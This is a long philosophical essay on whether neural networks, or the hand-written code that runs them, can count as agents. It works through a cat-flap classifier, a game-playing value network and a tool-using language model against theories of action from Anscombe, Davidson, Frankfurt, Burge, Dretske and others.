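# Agency in deep neural networks: whether a network can act when ordinary code carries out its outputs

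## What a neural network computes and what the code around it does

Something has agency if it can act, rather than only have things happen in it or to it. Healthy adults have agency and stones don't, but philosophers disagree about whether infants, insects and single-celled organisms do.

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which are set by training. It takes an input such as a photograph, a game position or a stretch of text and returns more numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat, an estimate of how good each move is, or a probability for every word fragment that might come next. Ordinary code then uses these numbers to pick an output, carries it out and runs the network again on whatever follows. Engineers build systems this way to play games, search the web and write software, and they routinely call them agents.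 It is contested whether anything in such a system acts and, if so, whether it is the network, the code around it, or the two together.

### Raising an arm

A woman raises her arm to greet a friend. Her arm would also go up if an experimenter held a magnetic coil to her head and sent a pulse into the part of her brain that drives movement. The two movements may look the same, but only the first is something she does. *Volition* (1961) quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's question, from the *Philosophical Investigations*, about what remains when we subtract the arm's going up from the raising of the arm. Scholars often credit that passage with prompting the modern theory of action, according to *Remarks on the "Thickness" of Action Description* (2022), because philosophers have been proposing answers ever since.

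The philosopher Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), distinguishes two questions that the arm example combines. The problem of agenthood is whether a system can act at all. The problem of action is which parts of its behaviour are acts and which merely happen to it. Philosophers have worked almost entirely on the problem of action because they studied adult humans, and hardly anyone doubted that adult humans could act. Nobody can assume this of a neural network, and if a system cannot act, none of its behaviour is an act. The problem of agenthood therefore comes first, though the two problems are not fully independent. Wong concedes that we can hardly judge whether a system acts without some idea of which of its behaviours would be acts.

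An artificial system may produce one output through what it has learned and another through a glitch in a circuit. This contrast looks much like the one between the greeting and the magnetic pulse. Wong accepts the contrast but denies that it makes the first output active in any substantial way. A thermostat can also work or break, and few people would say that a working thermostat acts.

The field's vocabulary also does little to settle whether a network can act. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions. Each agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions, a definition broad enough to include a cat flap with a camera. Wong points out that the book never defends the premise that artificial systems are agents.

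The question here is whether a network has what Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, calls minimal agency, the least a system needs to count as acting at all. People also make plans, feel emotions and reflect on their motives, but Butlin treats none of these as essential. Moral responsibility is a separate question. Minimal agency does require more than performing a function. A heart, for example, has a function and can perform it well or badly, but it isn't an agent.

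Wong describes two ways to find out whether something meets the standard for agency. The architectural approach resembles a physiologist's. It involves studying how systems that are plainly agents are organised inside, then asking what carries over to the doubtful case. Theorists with otherwise very different views take this approach. Some look for a faculty of reason, some for central control over peripheral reflexes, and some for a living body that maintains itself. The behavioural approach resembles that of a field biologist who has just met a new species and can only watch it and interact with it. The observer asks whether the thing behaves as though it were acting, and whether making sense of what it does requires ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, is a behavioural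 test.

Architectural judgements tend towards chauvinism, since they may exclude a real agent because its internal workings are unfamiliar, while behavioural judgements tend towards over-attribution. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people readily see agency in geometric figures moving on a screen. Wong concludes that an investigator needs both approaches, but gives more weight to architecture. Wong thinks people would stop attributing agency to a system that had met strict behavioural criteria if they found that nothing inside it could plausibly ground that agency.

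Wong used ChatGPT as the test case. One reason for doubt was that it did poorly on abstraction puzzles, but that result describes the models of 2024 and is now dated. A second reason, which is less dated, is that researchers know how they train these systems but cannot fully explain how the trained systems produce the abilities they observe. It is therefore worth being exact about what a network contains.

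### A function with weights

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.8, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.1, the sum is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, and 0.3 goes on to the next layer. "Deep" just means that there are many layers. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants together, the whole network is

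$$y = f_\theta(x)$$

where $x$ is a list of input numbers (the pixels of a photograph, say) and $y$ is a list of output numbers.

Programmers choose the form of $f$, including the number of layers and how they connect, and training determines $\theta$. Butlin describes how this worked for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was one of the defining advances in deep learning. The training procedure draws an image from a collection, runs the network on it, compares the output with the correct label and adjusts the weights so that the correct label would have scored a little higher. It then repeats these steps with other images. Training on examples that come with the correct output is called supervised learning. Butlin says that at every stage the network realises whatever function describes its transitions from inputs to outputs, and training brings that function closer to the one the engineers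 want.

A language model's weights do not change after training. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *Inference After Coding Agents* that the model therefore keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same point as $f(p) \rightarrow a$, where the model takes a prompt $p$ and returns an answer $a$. Anything from the last round that still matters has to be included in the next prompt. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as "a callable learned function", and such a function runs only when something calls it. In all the systems discussed here, control code does this, using hand-written loops, conditionals and function calls to run the network, select among its outputs and carry them out.

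### Three examples

Example A is a cat flap. A camera photographs whatever is outside the door, and a classifier, a network that assigns an input to categories, gives each category a probability. The last layer produces a raw score $z_i$ for each category $i$, and a fixed formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

AlexNet does this for 1,000 categories. The cat flap can make do with three.

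```
photo = camera.take_picture()
p = network(photo)         # cat 0.94, fox 0.04, other 0.02
if p["cat"] > 0.9:
    flap.open()
```

The code opens the flap when the network's score for "cat" is above 0.9. The flap therefore opens for an animal whose photograph scores 0.94 and stays shut for one whose photograph scores 0.88, even though "cat" is still by far the most likely category. A programmer can let the second animal in by lowering the threshold to 0.8, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. Retraining the network changes which photographs score above 0.9, but the threshold stays the same. The network need not have been trained for use with doors, and the same weights would work in a program that sorts holiday pictures.

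Example B plays a simple video game. Its network is a value network, which estimates how good a state or a possible move is. An output of 2.7 for "right" means roughly that moving right next, and then playing as usual, should bring in a total of 2.7 points. The outputs are not probabilities, so they needn't sum to 1.

```
while not game.over:
    values = network(game.state)    # left 1.2, stay 0.4, right 2.7
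    move = argmax(values)           # "right"
    game.send(move)
```

The function `argmax` returns the option with the largest value, so the program moves right. Because the move changes the game, the network's next input depends on its last output. DQN, a system that learned from the score to play Atari games at a human level, works similarly. Its network estimates the value of each joystick action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate.

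If a programmer replaces `argmax` with `argmin`, the weights and values stay the same, but the program now makes the worst-rated move at every step. So the values alone don't determine what the program does. The `argmax` line also contains no information about the game. The same line would work for a different game if the program used a network for that game and its list of moves.

Example C is a language model that uses a tool. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain the network with the prompt "The cat sat on the". A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it, so the list for "sat" might come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. The network uses the final list for the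 last token to compute a probability for every possible next token, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". To get more than one token, a program selects one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network on the longer text.

A tool call is text in a fixed format in which the model names an operation, for example `{"tool": "read_file", "path": "notes.txt"}`. The network produces it token by token, like any other text. The harness, which is all the control code and configuration around the language model, then detects the format, runs the operation and appends the result to the model's input.

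```
context = instructions + tool_list + request
while True:
    text = ""
    while True:
        p = network(context + text)    # a probability for every token
        token = sample(p)              # draw one at random, weighted by p
        if token == end_marker: break
        text = text + token            # the token joins the next input
    context = context + text
    call = find_tool_call(text)
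    if call is None: return text       # no tool call: this is the answer
    context = context + run(call)      # the result joins the next input
```

The code around the network runs two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop builds a piece of text by running the network once per token. The outer loop alternates between text and tool results until a piece of text contains no tool call.

The sampling step looks like a decision, but it takes place outside the network. According to Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores for the next token, and only then does a selection step pick one. That step can always take the top-scoring token, in which case it "simply applies a fixed rule to the model's scores", or it can draw at random.

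Suppose the next token is the name of a tool, with each name counted as one token, and the network gives `read_file` a probability of 0.70, `search` 0.25 and `delete_file` 0.05. Code that always picks the most probable token will read the file every time, but code that samples from these probabilities will delete a file in about one run out of twenty. Programmers can adjust the probabilities by dividing every score by a number called the temperature, $T$, before the softmax. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ they become about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.0045, so sampling deletes a file about once in 220 runs, even though the network's weights haven't changed.

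If the deletion does happen, it would be a mistake to conclude that the network's scores favoured it. Shkolnikov calls this kind of mistake selection misattribution. In Shkolnikov's example, someone asks a model to choose a number from one to ten in secret, runs it with no randomness until the final question, and then samples the answer. Different runs can give different numbers even though the model's state was identical in all of them up to that question, so the variation can only have come from the final draw.

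Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that random variation from this kind of sampling is neither choice nor authorship. That is hard to dispute for the draw taken by itself, because the same line of code runs whether the tokens spell out a poem or a command to delete a file. Standard reinforcement-learning agents (systems that learn from reward) also rely on a sampling mechanism outside the network, as Gu, De and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They found that when a language model has to make random picks in its own text, the picks don't follow the intended probabilities, though strong models can convert a supplied random seed into picks that do.

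### Where the line falls

The table sorts the parts of each example by where they come from.

| Example | What the network returns | What training sets | What programmers write by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cat flap | A probability for each category | The weights that turn pixels into probabilities | The list of categories, the 0.9 threshold, the command that opens the flap |
| B. Game player | A value for each move | The weights that turn a game state into values | The list of moves, the `argmax` rule, the command that sends the move |
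| C. Language model with tools | A probability for each possible next token | The weights that turn text into probabilities, and through them much of which tool the text names, with what arguments, and when to stop | The instructions and tool descriptions, the sampling rule, both loops, the parser, the code that runs each tool |

The third row has more in the learned column. In A and B, a programmer listed every possible outcome in advance and wrote the rule that leads from numbers to outcome. In C, the programmer lists the tools but writes no rule for when to use each one, and the end marker that stops the inner loop is a token to which the network assigns a probability. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states that Claude determines when and how to call the tools, but that "The model never runs anything on its own." Other code runs the operation.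 Gunsilius and colleagues note that the model usually sits on a provider's server, while the program that executes its tool calls runs elsewhere.

People often use one name for both a network and the code around it. When Butlin writes of DQN's outputs, "DQN" means the network and the maximisation step together. Gunsilius and colleagues define a large language model as a neural network but then describe it as generating text by drawing tokens, so the name also covers the sampler. They report that people now mostly use "agent" for systems in which the model chooses the actions and their order. If a programmer fixed the sequence of calls beforehand, the system is called a workflow. By that usage, C is an agent and the cat flap isn't.

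*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) traces some of the confusion to two levels of description. At the functional level, an agent is a closed loop that perceives, keeps track of its task, acts and adjusts in pursuit of a goal. At the implementation level, it is a model coupled to a harness. Both descriptions can be true of the same system, but we need the second to work out which part does what, and even then the answer may be unclear. For example, in a procedure known as self-reflection, a program calls a language model to write an answer and then calls the same model to criticise it. Van Duijn and colleagues call it "a matter for debate" whether the model or the harness does the reflecting.

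### The objection

Someone who has followed the three examples may well feel that the matter is closed. The network returns numbers, and something else does things. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. The network only evaluates or classifies.
2. Fixed code selects among the network's outputs and executes the selection.
3. Whatever does not execute does not act.
4. So the network does not act.

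The conclusion follows from the premises. If the network only evaluates, then it does not execute, and by the third premise it does not act. But this conclusion covers only the network, so someone could accept the argument and still hold that the system as a whole acts.

The first premise is about what happens inside the learned component. It looks plainly right for the cat flap. For the game player, it is right about the form of the output, but those values may result from the rewards that earlier moves brought in. Whether such a history turns an estimate into something more is a question about learning. The premise is least secure for the language model, because a list of token probabilities gives little evidence about the computation behind it, which might or might not include something like planning several steps ahead. Direct evidence comes from experiments that remove planning code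 to see whether the behaviour survives, and from studies of the activity inside networks.

Source code is the best evidence on the second premise, since anyone who can read a program can see which lines select and which lines execute. The claim about execution is very secure, and Anthropic's documentation states it outright. The claim about selection is less certain. In the cat flap and the game player, a hand-written rule selects the outcome. In example C, the hand-written rule selects tokens, thousands of them in a long task, and which tool runs depends on the sequence they form. Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the harness can measure how much the surrounding code contributes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) draws on one such line of work to argue that nobody can credit a benchmark score to the weights alone, and describes the division of labour as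 "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." This gives the second premise some support, since it shows that the code contributes something, but it doesn't show that the code contributes everything of importance.

The third premise is a claim about what acting is, so no experiment could establish it, and its support has to come from the philosophy of action. One difficult case is a general who orders an attack but fires no weapon. Most people would still say that the general did something. A defender of the premise can reply that the general gave the order with a voice or a pen, and that a network has neither. Formal tests for agents, which use behaviour or causal structure, are also relevant. If such a test can identify an agent without information about which component carries out the output, anyone who trusts the test has a reason to doubt that execution is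 what matters.

The network may also be the wrong candidate for agency. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation apply primarily to the language model, and questions about dispositions to act apply primarily to the chatbot that engineers build by sampling from it. If they are right, example C could contain an agent even if the objection is sound.

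## What counts as acting in the philosophy of action

If something must carry out its own outputs in order to act, this should be true of people and animals as well as networks. Philosophers of action have examined claims like this for decades, with examples such as spilt coffee, a poisoned king and a spider crossing a table. Some of their accounts define intentional action, which a person does for a reason. Others define action more broadly, so that a spider or even a single cell might count as acting. On these broader accounts, a system could act without ever acting for a reason.

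### Answering "why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) builds an account of action on exchanges in which someone is asked why they are doing something and gives a reason. As Wong states the condition, people act intentionally exactly when they could say, from a first-person perspective, why they did what they did. For example, a woman rummaging in a drawer might say that she is looking for the scissors. She need not have rehearsed this reason, but it must be available to her.

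The first-person part is essential. A doctor can explain why your knee jerked under the hammer, and after a physiology course you could too, but you would be explaining it from the outside, as the doctor does.

The cat flap and the game player do not count as acting, whether or not their code is included as part of them, because neither can answer when asked why it did something. A programmer can explain why the flap opened, but that explanation gives a cause, not an agent's reason for acting.

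The tool-using model is a harder case. One run of its network yields only the probabilities for one token, so it takes the network and the inner loop together to produce an answer. Asked why it read `notes.txt`, the system may write that the user wanted a list of names and the file seemed likely to contain it. But the model's input includes the whole exchange, including the tool call. If a programmer pasted in a tool call that the model never produced, or gave the transcript to a different model, the answer would probably be much the same, and it would then show an ability to read transcripts, which any bystander has. To meet Anscombe's condition, the answer would have to draw on whatever led to the call, and the wording of the answer can't show whether it does.

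A network that fails the condition might still have minimal agency. Wong notes that on this view only human beings are genuine agents, because only they have the faculty of reason. Wong calls it chauvinistic to require every kind of agent to meet the conditions for healthy adult human agency.

### A belief and a desire

People often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He might also want a bottle of the cream soda Gus sells, and that want would make sense of the trip too, but it isn't why he went. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, argued that the want that explains the trip must be the one that caused it.

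Davidson's condition requires the agent to have a primary reason that causes the action "in the right way". A primary reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under some description, has that property.

On this account, a person is the agent of an event if and only if they did it intentionally under some description. The words "under some description" let the account cover things people do by mistake. Davidson distinguishes three ways I might spill my coffee: I spill it on purpose, I spill it on purpose thinking it is tea, or you jog my hand. Spilling the coffee is my action even when I think it is tea, because I meant to spill what was in the cup, and that was the same event. When you jog my hand, I am not the agent, because I did not mean to do it under any description.

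The network's score of 0.94 might be taken for a belief that a cat is outside, but nothing in the cat flap could be taken for a desire to let the cat in. According to Hurley's *Making Sense of Animals*, an intentional agent doesn't respond to a given perception in the same way every time, because what it does also depends on its goals, and it can try different means to the same end. The flap always responds to a given score in the same way and can do only one thing.

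In the game player, the 2.7 for "right" works somewhat like a belief about what moving right will bring. The `argmax` line works somewhat like a desire for more points, since swapping it for `argmin` reverses the behaviour. On this reading, only the network and the code together could have a primary reason. But the desire in the `argmax` line is minimal, because it has no connection to this particular game and no other desire to compete with. Fred Dretske looked for a better candidate in a system's learning history.

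The tool-using model does well by Hurley's criterion because it can try a new means to the same end. If `read_file` returns an error, and the outer loop passes that error back to the model, its next output may call `search` instead. Switching tools after an error doesn't prove that anything inside the network works as a belief or a desire, because a programmer could write a fixed rule that does the same.

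### What a network could do without doing something else first

Even a system with reasons would act only if it did something for those reasons. People do most things by doing other things. A queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, and she pours the poison by moving her hand, but she doesn't move her hand by doing anything else. Davidson calls actions like moving her hand primitive, and Arthur Danto called them basic. As Davidson reports Danto's view, a basic act such as moving a hand causes a further act, such as moving a stone. Davidson thought the two were the same act, and concluded: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." On his view, once the queen has moved her hand she has nothing left to do, although the poison has yet to take effect, so moving her hand and killing the king are one action under two descriptions.

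A description of what someone did can include the effects of their action. A man who moves his finger may thereby flip a switch, light a room and alert a prowler, and we can truly say that he did all of these. Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect. It applies only if the person did something intentionally. If an officer presses a button to call for tea and the button fires a torpedo that sinks a ship, the officer has sunk the ship, though unintentionally. If a wave throws the officer against the same button, the officer has not sunk the ship, because the officer did nothing intentional that caused it to sink.

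The example of the queen who poisons the king counts against the premise that whatever does not execute does not act. She carries out very little of the killing herself, yet nobody thinks the poison's role means she did not kill him. If a network had a basic action of its own, the code that ran the tool afterwards would be in the position of the poison. Davidson does treat accomplices differently, holding that if Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones has not shot Clifford. But a parser has no intentions of its own, so it is a poor match for Smith.

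A defender of the premise can weaken it to say that an agent must at least carry out its own basic action. There are three candidates for that action in the tool-using model.

One candidate for the network's action is producing the list of numbers. The network produces only this list without help, so the candidate suits anyone who wants the network alone to be the agent. But Davidson's condition requires an action to be intentional under some description, and it is hard to think of one for returning 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If producing those numbers counted as an action, producing the cat flap's 0.94 would too.

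Another candidate for the action is the token, which takes the sampler as well as the network to produce. Davidson observes that when I write the word "action", writing the "a" is already an action because I intend it as the start of a word I have yet to finish. A token could be an action in the same way only if something in the system is already directed at the finished call when the token appears.

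The finished tool call looks like the best candidate for an action, because it has an obvious description, such as "asking for `notes.txt`", under which it could serve an end. It can be an action even though it consists of many tokens. People who tie their shoelaces cannot say how their fingers move, but Davidson answers that they know the movements under a different description, as whatever it takes to tie the laces. The tokens could likewise be described as whatever it takes to name the tool. The network, the sampler and the inner loop produce the call together, before the parser and the tool code run, so on these terms the candidate agent is larger than the network and smaller than the whole harness.

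In the game player, the matching event is the selection of "right", which requires the `argmax` line. In the cat flap, it is the command to open, but that command is not issued for a reason.

### The climber and the parser

The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like one described by Davidson. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire would rationalise letting go, and they caused his hands to open, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

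The causal chain can also depart from the agent's plan outside the body. In another of Davidson's examples, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses badly, but the shot startles some wild pigs, which stampede and trample the victim to death. The man did act, since he fired the gun, but it sounds wrong to say he killed the victim intentionally.

In our three systems, hand-written code lies between the network and the result. Whether this code makes every such chain deviant depends on what is wrong with the climber's chain. One of several proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that the climber's movement isn't sensitive to the situation. The hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if the climber had noticed a safety latch. An executor is much more sensitive than the climber's nerves. If the path in the tool call names a different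 file, the executor opens a different file, and if the selected move is "left", it moves the character left. In this respect the code resembles the nerves and muscles that ordinarily carry out a decision to move an arm.

A second proposal is that forming the intention must be the proximate cause of the act, with nothing in between. If the tool call is the act, a system's parser does not come between the intention and the act, because it runs only after the tool call is complete.

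Real deviance is possible. Suppose a model writes a warning about a dangerous command and quotes an example in the exact format the parser looks for. The parser detects a tool call and deletes the file. The text caused the deletion, but even a system with beliefs and desires would not have deleted the file intentionally. This case is more like the one with the pigs than like a shot that hits its target.

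It is less clear whether the network acts when code samples its output at random. If the draw picks `delete_file`, which the network gave a low probability, the result looks more like the movement of a jogged hand than a choice, at least until the network's later runs complete the call or abandon it. Code that always takes the top-scoring token doesn't raise this problem.

So the hand-written code that carries out a network's outputs is usually an ordinary link in the causal chain. But unless the chain starts with a reason, this doesn't help show that the network acts. The cat flap's wiring is reliable but transmits no reason. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action, and called the resulting account "incomplete and unsatisfactory".

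### The spider's legs

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argues that a movement is an action when it is purposive and the agent guides it. He thought causal theorists were wrong to focus on what comes before a movement rather than on what happens during it. A movement is purposive if its course adjusts to compensate for disturbances. The agent can guide it without constantly intervening. For example, a driver who coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, is still guiding the car if ready and able to intervene.

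Acting in this sense does not require reasons. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls its legs and moves them to get from one place to another. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled them in the same pattern, the spider would not be walking. Frankfurt thought the two cases differ in the same way that raising an arm differs from having it go up.

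A follower of Davidson can answer that spiders might have intentions, and *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises that possibility by citing research on spider cognition. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) also criticizes recent versions of the guidance theory and argues that Anscombe's approach handles automatic and habitual actions better.

The cat flap system does not guide the flap's movement, because nothing corrects it if the flap sticks after the code has sent the opening command. The game player does adjust. If an enemy knocks the character to the left, the next game state includes the change, the values change in response and the program steers back. The tool-using model adjusts after each token in the inner loop and after each tool result in the outer one. In both systems the corrections depend on what the network has learned, but they happen only because a loop keeps calling the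 network. A single run of the network ends before its output has any effect, so the network alone cannot guide what follows.

But a thermostat also compensates for disturbances. Frankfurt excludes such cases by requiring that the adjustments be the agent's own. When the light fades, your pupils widen, and that movement is purposive, but it is made by a mechanism in you rather than by you. This requirement works well for people and spiders, which we already take to be agents. It doesn't help with a game-playing system, because there we are trying to find out whether the loop is an agent or only a mechanism. In Wong's terms, Frankfurt solves the problem of action but assumes that the problem of agenthood is already solved.

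### The whole organism

In his account of primitive agency, Tyler Burge grounds action in "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" (quoted in Wong). The behaviour must come from the individual's central capacities and not purely from its sub-systems. The central capacities may coordinate the sub-systems, or they may coordinate with the parts that carry out a movement. Burge allows that some single-celled organisms meet this condition, although they have no nervous system. The idea comes from physiology, where a reflex is an inflexible response under peripheral control and an action is flexible behaviour of the whole animal.

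Read literally, this excludes all three systems, because none is an organism. A defender of artificial agency would have to argue that "organism" can be replaced with something like "integrated system", but that substitution conflicts with accounts that tie agency to life.

If we allow this, the cat flap is a reflex, with one stimulus and one response. The game player has a centre of sorts, since every move depends on one network that receives the whole game state, but with a single joystick it has almost nothing to coordinate. The tool-using model has more to coordinate, since one network's outputs determine which of several tools run, in what order and with what arguments. In both cases the network would be the central capacity and not, on its own, the agent, because Burge attributes action to the individual that has the capacity, much as we say that a woman waved and not that her motor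 cortex did.

Dividing a system's work between a network, a sampler and a parser can't alone show that the system doesn't act. The worry that such a division leaves no room for an agent also arises for people, who do act. The dissertation *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* discusses how a person's movements can count as the whole person's doing if they are caused by mental states, which are only parts of the person. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

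### Acting without moving anything

All these candidates involve sending an output somewhere. But Davidson also counted deciding and computing as primitive actions, and listed taking a square root among the things that people can only do intentionally. Wong contrasts someone who reasons their way to the solution of a problem with someone who has the solution occur to them while their mind wanders. Only the first person has done anything to solve the problem, although neither has moved. Bodily agency comes first in humans and other animals, but Wong sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have mental agency without it.

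If that is right, saying that a network only evaluates does not show that it cannot act. A judge who evaluates the evidence is doing something, and no clerk has to carry it out. The premise about execution would then apply only to acts that change something outside the agent.

A pocket calculator takes square roots, but nobody thinks it acts. Davidson's remarks about mistakes suggest that this is because it doesn't try to do anything. A person who miscalculates is still calculating, and so still acting, because they are trying to get the sum right. A calculator with a faulty chip displays the wrong digits without having tried to display the right ones. The cat flap and the game player seem to be like the calculator in this respect. A language model that writes out its working before it answers is a better candidate, since it may reject an earlier line and start again. That process needs the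 sampler and the inner loop, so the candidate is again more than the network alone. A single run of the network might contain something like weighing options, but only a study of the network's internal activity could show it.

One objection is that only something with a mind can reason or decide, so calling a model's output reasoning assumes, without proof, that the model has a mind. Wong describes a broader version, in which actions rest on reasons and nothing can have reasons without some understanding.

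One reply is that animals act without language. *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019) argues that higher animals act intentionally and for reasons, against a long tradition of attributing only "mere behaviour" to animals. It holds that critics have confused the ability to act for reasons with the ability to reflect on those reasons. Hurley likewise thinks an animal can have reasons it has not conceptualised.

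This reply removes language from the requirements for action but not the mind, because a chimpanzee that acts for a reason still perceives and wants things. A language model uses language fluently, but it is doubtful whether it perceives or wants anything. Burge's example of single cells goes further, since primitive action does not necessarily require a mind. But these cells only move about, and nobody suggests that they decide, so the example supports the idea of bodily action without a mind but not mental action without one. Anyone who says that a model acts just by reasoning therefore has to show that it has a mind, or adopt a view such as Daniel Dennett's, on which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes sense of its behaviour.

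### Degrees of agency

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, give up the search for a single condition. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

1. representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it
2. having goals or a value function, and directing resources towards them
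3. assigning expected values to the available behaviours
4. selecting and starting behaviour on that basis
5. planning and self-monitoring
6. learning from mismatches between expectation and outcome
7. doing all this more or less without outside control

Nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches, which start one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus, rank lowest and have hardly any agency. A sponge larva has a low agency profile. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and turns itself on and off as the dust level varies also has a low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent.

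The cat flap with its code belongs in the same category as the light switch. The network on its own does not, because Chai and Railton say that people do not typically consider image classifiers agents, "as they take no actions other than performing prediction and categorization". That describes how people use the word "agent". It would be circular as an argument that classifiers are not agents, since whether a categorisation can be an action is part of the dispute.

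The game player's capacities are split between its network and its code. The network represents the game state and assigns each move an expected value, and the `argmax` line selects the move with the highest value. The network learned during training and has stopped learning if its weights no longer change. Chai and Railton call AlphaZero an artificial agent, but AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had far richer capacities than a program that picks the best of three moves.

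They rate language-model systems that use tools and make plans much higher, while noting that people still supply most of the goals. They say that a language model by itself "cannot act on its own", because it has no inherent capacity to act except in response to prompts. This fits awkwardly with their own scale, which includes a light switch at the bottom because the switch responds to external stimuli, as a model does when it responds to a prompt. A better reason for the verdict is that the model by itself doesn't select or start anything.

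Another of Chai and Railton's examples counts against the premise that only executors act. Software in smart glasses can track how someone carries out a task and change its instructions as the work proceeds. The wearer makes every physical movement, yet they class the software as a situated agent, one that acts on its surroundings indirectly. Someone who accepts the premise has to say either that the software does nothing or that giving an instruction is already a kind of execution. If giving an instruction counts as execution, a tool call should too.

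### Verdicts

In the table, "open" means that the answer depends on something the condition doesn't settle, such as what happens inside the network or whether the system is the kind of thing that can be an agent. Burge has two rows because the answer depends heavily on the word "organism".

| Account | Cat flap: network | Cat flap: with code | Game player: network | Game player: with code | Tool-using model: network | Tool-using model: with code |
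|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe: can answer "why?" | No | No | No | No | No | Open |
| Davidson: belief and desire cause it in the right way | No | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Open |
| Frankfurt: the agent guides the movement | No | No | No | Open | No | Open |
| Burge, read literally | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Burge, with "integrated system" for "organism" | No | No | No | Doubtful | No | Open |
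| Chai and Railton: profile of capacities | No | Barely | Some capacities, but no selection | Yes, low profile | No | Yes, higher profile |

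## Whether learning turns an output into an action

A programmer can write code that works roughly like a belief or a desire. The `argmax` line in the game player works roughly like a desire for points, but it is there because the programmer wanted points. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske proposed that we can tell whether a reason belongs to the system itself by whether the system learned to respond to it. If he was right, which part of a system carries out an output matters very little compared with how that output came to follow from the input.

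### Red pellets

A bird pecks at all sorts of things as it explores. Some of them are red pellets, which taste good, and after a while the bird picks out the red pellets and eats them. Its visual system entered a certain state at the sight of a red pellet even before this happened. Learning connected that state to pecking. Butlin uses the bird to illustrate the three conditions that Dretske places on action:

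1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

An output of type B is then an action if an R-state causes it through the connection that learning established. The bird's pecking is such an action. If the state had occurred with pebbles instead of pellets, pecking would have brought no reward and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets. He is even willing to say that the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it, and that this belief causes the pecking because of what it is about.

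The desire comes from the same history. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that Dretske identifies a pure desire for a result with the tendency to form a link between an internal state and a movement when the movement produces that result.

A state that represents something can misrepresent it. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, gives the example of a cat named Zoey, who learned as a kitten to come running at the sound of food pouring into her dish. If the sound of pouring marbles triggers the same internal state, that state is in error, because learning gave it the function of indicating food. A gas gauge that nobody relied on would have no such function, so its readings could not be in error.

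Dretske's theory also depends on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When the temperature in Ludwig's house drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the drop triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater. The thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired it that way, and Dretske calls this wiring a structuring cause. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he says that moving a computer's mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. Similarly, events in the bird's nerves trigger each peck, while the bird's reasons explain why those events lead to pecking.

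### What the programmer wired and what training wired

In a system built around a neural network, programmers write some of the links between input and output, and training produces the others. Under Dretske's conditions, only the learned links can make an output an action.

Training linked certain pixel patterns to a high score for "cat" in the cat flap's network. A programmer then linked the high score to the opening of the flap, much as an electrician links a thermostat to a heater. If the system acts at all, its action starts with the network's score. The opening can at most be a later stage of that action, since Dretske lets behaviour extend beyond the body into its effects. A motion sensor could trigger the same line of code, `flap.open()`, and nothing that system did would be an action.

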